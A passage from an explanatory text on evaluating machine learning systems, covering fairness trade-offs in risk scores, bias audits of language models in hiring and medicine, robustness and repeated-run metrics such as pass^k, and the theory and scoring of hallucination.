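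This conflict caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held. The recorded rate of reoffending within two years was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal, this difference would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raises the false positive rate when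 precision is fixed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score for truly negative people in both groups. Call these averages x and y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

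p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the division is impossible.

The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges. It shows that almost any risk score violates some natural fairness criterion, so a violation is not enough to show that the score is badly designed. The theorem doesn't show whether COMPAS was fair.

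### Three replies

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Accepting approximate equality therefore helps when base rates are close, but not much when they are 50% and 20%. At the precision and miss rate in the table, base rates of 22% and 20% give false positive rates of 8.5% and 7.5%, a gap that many people would accept.

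Another reply is that the labels may be misleading. The usual label for reoffending is a new arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than behaviour. Better labels might bring the base rates closer together or push them further apart. The theorem would still hold, but the numbers that go into it would change. In the health-risk case, equalising error rates in the prediction of cost would not have solved the problem, because the program was predicting the wrong quantity.

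The most useful reply in practice is to choose the criterion according to the decision. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for proportional representation, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, false positives cause the harm, so unequal false positive rates are a serious complaint. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support, where a missed case leaves someone without help. A doctor who reads a score as a probability needs it to be calibrated for every group. Even then, defendants and judges may want different things from the same score, and separate thresholds for each group can equalise one error rate only by treating people with the same score differently.

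### Audits of language models in hiring

Economists test for bias in hiring by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the replies. Researchers now run the same experiment on language models.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job advertisements. The study used 24,024 pairs of candidates with identical education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited the white-named candidates more often by 2.12 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with 108 big US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no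 significant gap. Two of the nine results are not significant after a correction for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that later training to correct bias caused it. That is plausible, but their older generation is a single model, and they didn't test the cause. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and offered the same explanation. Other experiments had different results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes one with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. In another University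 of Washington study, three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers test for bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models rate, accept or rank applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, in 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In ratings, Black-named job applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which was too small to be significant. Being first on a list of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one they measured. When shown candidates with identical content and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore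 varied the quality of the applications in their main ranking test to disguise its purpose.

A model that shows no bias when a job posting is worded neutrally may still show it with other wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with differently worded postings. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates by 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means no overlap. These effects are very large, but they depended mainly on an explicit label giving the candidate's group. Real résumés rarely include one, so the result is better evidence of what a model can do than of what a typical applicant will encounter.

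### Audits in medicine

*EQUITRIAGE* tested five models in 374,275 evaluations of emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records. Each model used a five-level scale to rate how urgently a patient needed care. Young and Matthews then swapped the patient's gender and first name and compared the two ratings across 9,346 pairs. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

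A model may change its answer when somebody repeats the same question, so a change of rating is not always bias. The direction of the changes is more informative. When DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings differed, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34. Nemotron changed its ratings far more often than either, but its ratio was 0.92, slightly against men, so much of what looks like sensitivity to gender may be instability. DeepSeek's ratings were also nearly equally calibrated for men and women when Young and Matthews compared them with hospital admissions, so an audit that checked only calibration would have missed its tendency to rate women as less urgent.

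The same researchers found little bias in the treatment of pain, where doctors have long undertreated minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, some in several configurations, cases that varied only in the patient's race and sex. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in rated pain was within one point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered much more. The same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings, because the first of their two studies, with four models and six cases, could not rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points.

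Some audits that go beyond race and sex find larger effects. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients, with no clinical justification.

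The direction of the bias varies, however. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness, collecting 2.04 million responses. A mental health referral was 12.2 percentage points less likely for a Black transgender woman than for a patient with no sociodemographic description, and 7.7 points less likely for a homeless patient. The gaps narrowed when the case gave clearer diagnostic information. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with no racial bias in pain ratings will be fair to a homeless patient with dizziness. It has to test the model on the decisions it plans to use it for.

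### Small groups

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients in a test set belong to a minority group, and a system classifies 70% of them correctly, compared with 95% of the other patients. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, so the 25-point gap between the groups lowers overall accuracy by only half a point.

Calculating results for each group helps, but the estimates for small groups are uncertain. If ten of those 200 patients have the disease and the system misses three, its miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The true rate might be lower than the majority's or far higher. Combining characteristics, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin colour and gender, can reveal gaps that analysing either one alone would miss, but it makes each group even smaller.

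Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if a system had no bias, 1,386 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 69 apparent differences. Auditors correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, and comparisons involving small groups are the least likely to meet that standard. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed the problem by planting artificial disparities in their data to see which ones their method would find. It reliably found the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

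Invented cases avoid the shortage of patients, because a researcher can generate thousands of pairs of cases for any group, identical except for the patient's name. But this test measures only how a model responds to the name. It can't detect whether the model misreads symptoms that are more common in one group, since both versions of the patient have the same symptoms.

### Removing the group label

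Deleting race, gender and similar labels from the input does not necessarily remove bias. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the rule that assigns scores is never given a person's group and can still be biased. A postcode can indicate race, and a list of medicines can indicate sex. Young and Matthews cite work in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites the recognition of race in medical images. Deleting labels also does not correct a biased prediction target. The health-risk algorithm would have underestimated Black patients' needs even without any record of their race, because the bias was in the costs it was trained to predict.

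Deleting patient details can still reduce bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut the share of changed ratings for Gemini-3-Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the researchers repeated an identical case. Agreement with human triage ratings fell by 2.3% in relative terms. Hiding all three details also removed DeepSeek's tilt against women, but a ratio of 1.25 remained when the researchers hid only name and gender. Doctors need to know a patient's age, so a hospital might not be able to hide all three.

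If a hospital or employer deletes group labels from its records, nobody can calculate the model's error rates by group. The organisation can avoid this by hiding the labels from the model and keeping them for the people who audit it.

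## Brittleness under changed conditions and repeated runs

In Young and Matthews's audit of emergency ratings, Nemotron-3-Super was only slightly biased against men, but its ratings were very unstable when the name and gender changed. A hospital might accept the slight bias and still reject the model, because those changes should not alter so many ratings. Evaluators can test for this instability in four ways.

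| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New setting | The place or source the cases come from | A tumour detector moves to a hospital with another make of scanner |
| Drift | The world, after training has ended | A fraud detector meets a scam that criminals invented last month |
| Rewording or alteration | Wording, format or irrelevant detail, but not the right answer | A patient describes the same symptoms in a more anxious tone |
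| Plain repetition | Nothing | Someone puts the same question to a chatbot five times |

A new setting and drift are both forms of distribution shift, which means that the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in training. The inputs may look different, as with the new scanner, or the base rate may differ. The correct answer for the same input may also change, as when a bank starts to classify as fraud a type of payment it used to allow. Setting mattered for Epic's first sepsis model, which ranked patients much better at some hospitals than at others.

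Drift can make a program less reliable even when nobody has changed it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the program was raising false alerts. A language model that runs on a company's servers may itself change, which is a reason to retest it after updates.

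A system can fail when familiar inputs arrive in unusual numbers. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and it says they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late. Tests with one dead light at a time would probably have missed the problem.

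Rewording and repetition tests matter most for language models. These models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Users can often turn the randomness down to zero, but some variation may remain because the servers may add numbers in a different order from one request to the next. Evaluators therefore need the repetition test to interpret the rewording test. If a model changes 10% of its answers when someone repeats the questions exactly, and 12% when someone rewords them, the new wording probably accounts for very little of the change.

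### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test but fails under more demanding conditions. The bear detector's reliance on snow is an example.

In the simplest demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it still sorted them by position. Position matched the training labels as well as shape did, so nothing in the training pictures counted sorting by position as a mistake.

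Geirhos and colleagues also discuss a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on X-rays from others. The detector could identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scans, and use it to predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more cases than others.

In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia appears in 300 of A's and 20 of B's. A program gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one, without using any information about the lungs. Of the 320 scans with pneumonia, 94% come from A, compared with 42% of the 1,680 without it. The program's AUROC is 0.76, higher than that of Epic's sepsis model in its early validation. Within either hospital, or at a third one, the program's AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for random scores.

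A developer could catch this shortcut by calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital, or by training without one hospital's scans and then testing on them. Both checks require a record of which hospital each scan came from.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another mechanism in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the test set. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered ones, especially pixelated ones. Models that detect diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern when tested on images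 from a type of camera not used in training.

A model learns a shortcut when the data favor the wrong rule. Underspecification is a different problem, in which the data don't determine which rule the model learns. One copy of a bear detector might rely on snow and another on the shape of the head, and both will pass if every bear in the test set stands in snow.

The remedies also differ. Adding photographs of bears on grass to the training data would stop the snow rule from working during training. When the data fit more than one rule, a developer can train several copies of the model and keep the one that does best on a stress test, which uses deliberately difficult conditions. But the stress test covers only the conditions it includes. If the developer later retrains the model, even on exactly the same data with new random numbers, the old results may no longer apply.

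The 2020 experiments used models far smaller than today's. Training on more varied data should remove some shortcuts, because fewer coincidental patterns hold across all of the data. But two models with the same score may still behave differently under other conditions.

### Ratios and worst conditions

The simplest measure of brittleness is a ratio:

relative robustness = performance under changed conditions / baseline performance

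Rabanser and colleagues scored agents this way. The model that lost nearly half its accuracy on HELM's altered reading-comprehension test has a ratio of 0.54. A model that answers only 30% of questions correctly, with or without typing errors, has a perfect ratio of 1, so evaluators have to report baseline accuracy next to the ratio.

Worst-condition performance is the lowest score across all the conditions tested. It resembles worst-group accuracy, with conditions in place of groups of people. For example, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from a folder of messy files. Each model ran in several harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. Changing the harness doesn't change the model or the task.

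The choice of harness made little difference on average, with the five harnesses scoring between 42.9% and 45.2% across models, but it mattered more for individual models. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded for each of the top five models, along with the ratio of the worst harness's success rate to the best's.

| Model | Average over harnesses | Best harness | Worst harness | Worst / best |
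|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 65.3% | 55.4% | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 63.7% | 54.1% | 0.85 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 56.0% | 38.1% | 0.68 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best average by 0.6 points, but its worst-harness score is 4.6 points below Claude Fable 5.2's. A company whose customers bring their own harness should probably choose by the worst-harness score, while one that controls which harness its staff use can ignore it.

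The lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance, and this effect grows with the number of conditions tested. A fair comparison therefore uses the same conditions for every model, with many cases in each. ShellBench has nine attempts per task in each harness, but only 100 tasks, so small differences between these columns mean little. Koc also works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw's first-place score is a tie because it led by only a hundredth of a point.

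### At least once or every time

Two similarly named measures summarize repeated attempts at the same tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k.

Let p be the chance of success on a single try. If the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

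If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. A system can therefore have an almost perfect pass@4 and still be unreliable across repeated runs.

The right measure depends on whether failures are caught and discarded. A programmer who can automatically check four versions of some code needs only one that works, so the relevant measure is pass@4, the chance that at least one of the four is correct. If an agent sends refunds to four customers and nobody checks the amounts, the relevant measure is pass^4, the chance that all four refunds are correct.

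The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for every task. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the difference matters a great deal. Each system below succeeds in 90% of single attempts:

| How the successes are spread | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 90% chance | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% have an even chance | 98.75% | 81.25% |
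| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

The single-attempt score alone doesn't determine pass^4, which could be anywhere from 65.6% to 90% here, so evaluators have to run the repeats and score them task by task. Raising a task's observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average when there are few attempts. For a system that succeeds in 7 of 8 attempts, this method gives 0.875⁴, or 58.6%. But only 35 of the 70 ways to pick four of those eight attempts exclude the failure, so the unbiased estimate is 50%.

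Many studies use a weaker check, repeating a whole test and reporting how much the total score varies. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran several models five times on exam questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. The standard deviation of the total was between 0.10 and 0.58 percentage points. The ranking of the models never changed, which is good evidence that it wasn't luck.

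A stable total score is weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Its total would stay within about two percentage points of 90% in most runs, yet about 180 answers would switch between right and wrong from one run to another. The totals in the Scrum study may well reflect steady answers, but a user who cares about one question needs to see the results for that question across the five runs. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, and *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* warns against treating low variability as correctness.

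### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test, released in November 2026, that combines repetition with small changes to the question. The test has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four related prompts. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of an image that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

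The team ran 18 models repeatedly. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can do the task at all, by checking that it succeeds at least once. Family pass^4 measures consistency, and requires the model to be correct on all the related prompts in every repeated attempt.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached 100% on the at-least-once measure. On the all-correct measure they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Even the best model, which solved every task at least once, also failed 7.6% of them at least once. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main chart solved nearly every task at least once but scored only 18.6% on the all-correct measure, which points to inconsistency more than to missing ability.

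Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual problems than on text and symbol problems, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the misreading. The 73% is a share of all errors, not an error rate for pictures, so it depends partly on how many prompts involve pictures. Some categories are also very small. The one on causes and hypothetical situations has two families, or eight prompts, which is too few to show whether models are reliable at that kind of reasoning.

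The team started from social-media posts about silly mistakes by AI, then wrote new prompts and tried each one four times on five models. It kept a prompt only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but the resulting scores are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot gets an everyday question wrong. A model that scored 92.4% on these prompts would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions, since the filter would have removed most of those.

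The filter can also put the five screening models at a disadvantage. Some prompts stayed in because one of those models failed them, while other models' failures had no effect on the selection. Two of the five were Google's own, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's.

Google built this test and used it to rank its own models against its competitors'. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, but outsiders can inspect only about a fifth of the prompts. Keeping the rest private stops other companies from training on them, though it can't stop Google from doing so. An independent group could write new families of prompts to the same rules and check whether the ranking holds.

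The scores may also become outdated quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models on the test over the previous six months. At the same time, Google opened a three-week competition to collect everyday questions that models still get wrong. New questions will keep the test difficult, but scores from different editions won't be comparable unless the test keeps some of the old questions.

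### Medical questions under stress

In medicine, wording can change simply because a patient is frightened. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on altered medical narratives. Emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on the study's index from 6.53 to 3.98, a 39% drop and the largest among the four models.

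In the study's test of recognising contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases in which the other three models stayed correct. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 12.5% runs from about 4% to 27%. All four models did equally well at judging urgency, with a flip rate of about 5%. A hospital would have found no difference between them if it had tested only urgency, and might have ruled out GPT-5 for a job it could do if it had tested only emotional wording. GPT-5 has since had several successors, so the result is more useful as a warning about this kind of failure than as an assessment of current products.

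*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) put models through five stress tests on medical questions, which included removing or replacing images, changing the format, and altering the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Models with similar leaderboard scores reacted very differently. Some relied on shortcuts in the format, and some gave made-up justifications for their answers.

The study averages the five tests into one robustness score between 0 and 1, with higher values for greater stability. Stability doesn't mean the same thing in each test, so a buyer would learn more from the five separate results than from their average. A good model should give the same answer when someone reorders the answer options. If someone removes the X-ray that a question depends on, a good model should respond that it can't answer. A model that still picks the right option may have guessed from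 the text or been trained on the question. If someone substitutes a picture that shows a different disease, the right answer changes, and a model that repeats its old answer is wrong.

### Who chooses the changes

When evaluators reword a prompt to test a model, they have to judge whether the right answer has stayed the same. This is easy for a typing error and harder for emotional wording in a medical case. Panic can be a symptom, so a doctor might reasonably rate a terrified patient as more urgent than a calm one with the same complaint. One prompt in a related set can also be harder than the others, since counting six overlapping mugs is more work than counting three. Before concluding that a model is brittle, evaluators can give both versions to people who don't know the purpose of the test. If their answers differ too, the change probably altered the task.

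The scoring rule matters as much. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files it was based on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness but only one of nine in OpenClaw. Because an attempt must meet every criterion to pass, those that only left out the sources got the same mark as one that recommended a closed restaurant. The user had asked for the sources, so these were real failures, but someone who only wanted a recommendation would hardly have noticed them.

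A good score also applies only to the changes the testers tried. Kelly and colleagues limited Humanity's First Exam to single questions with no tools so that the results would reflect the model rather than the software around it. The scores can't show how a model behaves at the fortieth step of a booking. Once a test is public, developers can also train for the particular changes in it. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on distorted pictures and found that they beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on. But classifiers trained on pictures with random black and white specks were still unreliable on another kind of random noise that looks much the same to a person.

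## Hallucination and how it is counted

A hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. A statement can meet one of these standards, truth or source support, and fail the other.

Evaluators can check a statement for truth, by comparing it with the world, or for support, by comparing it with a particular source. If a hospital letter gives a 54-year-old patient's age as 45, a summary that repeats "45" is supported but false. A summary that gives her age as 54 is true, but the letter doesn't support it, so the model either guessed or took the number from somewhere else. Readers of a summary, translation or transcript mostly care about support, because they want to know what the source contains, while someone who asks a chatbot a question without giving it any documents cares about truth.

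Researchers also disagree about which wrong answers count as hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, errors from stale training data, and cases where a search tool fetched irrelevant documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes any plausible falsehood, even one that contradicts the user's own prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten tries. Fan and colleagues would probably call that a reasoning error. "I don't know" isn't a hallucination under either definition, and a guess the model clearly labels as one isn't presented as fact.

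Researchers disagree about the word "hallucination". In medicine, it means perceiving something that isn't there, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a language model's error is fundamentally different. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for when patients with memory loss fill a gap with invented details and believe them. This term fits better in one respect, since the model produces a plausible detail where it lacks a fact. But it suggests memory and belief, which are as debatable in a language model as perception is. Others use "confabulation" more narrowly, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

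### Why a language model guesses

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, which leads it to make some false statements even if all the text is true. Later training should remove them, but the usual tests reward guessing.

The argument about pretraining is a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. The two tasks are generating valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of plausible texts that are wrong. The error rate is the probability that the model generates a wrong text. Then

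error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from an imaginary test. Half of its cases are valid texts, as common as they are in the training data, and half are random wrong ones. The language model serves as the judge. A text passes if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/E, and there are two ways for the judge to be mistaken:

- A wrong text passes. Each such text has a probability above 1/E, so the share of wrong texts that pass can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them.
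- A valid text fails. The share of training text that fails is the same, give or take δ, as the share of the model's own output that fails. Some of that output is wrong. The rest is valid but adds up to at most V/E, because there are at most V such texts and each has a probability of at most 1/E.

Each kind of text makes up half of the test, so the two shares add up to twice the misjudgement rate. The two cases together include all the wrong texts the model generates, so this sum is at most the error rate plus V/E plus δ. Rearranging gives the formula.

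V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. For a yes-or-no question, the term is so large that the bound is useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The other correction, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise training could improve the model just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ.

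The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of grammar and use them to reject an ungrammatical sentence it has never seen. But it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if it has never seen the date, it can only guess.

To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of any further statements would concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. The facts seen once are a gauge of the facts never seen. The model may well have memorised the one obituary that it did see. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

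error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here the singleton rate is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N allows for chance in which facts the data include, and can be significant. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ close to zero, the error rate is at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so with enough data the bound is nearly the best possible.

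### Grading that rewards a guess

Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

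If developers train or select models with these tests, a model that guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues doubt that yet another hallucination benchmark would help while the main ones keep rewarding guesses. They would rather change the existing benchmarks so that each question states a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns, on average,

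p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 points for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) At t = 0 the scoring is the ordinary kind. The arithmetic is the same as in the cost rule for a classifier's threshold, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm and a lost point in place of a miss.

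Other researchers had already used penalties, so the newer part of the proposal is stating the target in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers can keep disagreeing about which penalty is fair. Stating the target lets a single model adjust its caution and score best at every level.

### Weak points in the theory

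The lower bound applies only to the model that comes out of pretraining, because later training often disturbs the calibration that the proof relies on. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, and point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of limited use as a chatbot. Other theorists they cite have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output.

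The claim about grading has a different weakness. A proof and a survey of benchmarks can show that guessing raises scores, but not that this is why today's models guess. Developers also use private tests, which may be scored differently. A direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often they make things up.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always guess when they don't know the answer. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and more likely to give false answers about the obscure ones. They suggest that the training data contains a little information about obscure works,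 enough to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to make it right. This explanation fits the incentive to guess, but the results also suggest that models have learned to abstain in the easiest cases.

A shortage of facts in training does not explain why a model misreports a document it has just retrieved, either. The proposed scoring also does not account for how serious an error is. It penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong drug dose, and a biography with one false sentence as much as one with twenty. A confidence target helps only if the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right.

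### The denominator decides the rate

Two hypothetical models receive the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Calculation for A | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 / 100 | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per question | 35 / 100 | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 35 / 95 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
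| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 35 / 40 | 87.5% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong | 60 − 35 | 25 | 40 |

A ranks first on accuracy, but B does better in every other row. A company could truthfully advertise A's "hallucination rate" as 35%, or a critic could give it as 87.5%.

The rate per attempt suits someone who reads only the answers a model gives and wants to know how many are false. The rate per question not answered correctly measures how often the model makes something up, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't produce the right answer. This second rate can rise even when the model makes no more false statements. Suppose model B learns 20 of the answers it had left blank, so that it now has 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. The rate goes up from 20% to 33.3% because the denominator has shrunk from 50 to 30.

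Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones gives the score at t = 0.5, where each error loses one point. At t = 0.75, model A would score −45 and model B 20. The models tie if a wrong answer loses 0.4 points, which corresponds to a t of about 0.29. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer deserves a larger penalty than that should prefer B.

### HalluHard: long answers with citations

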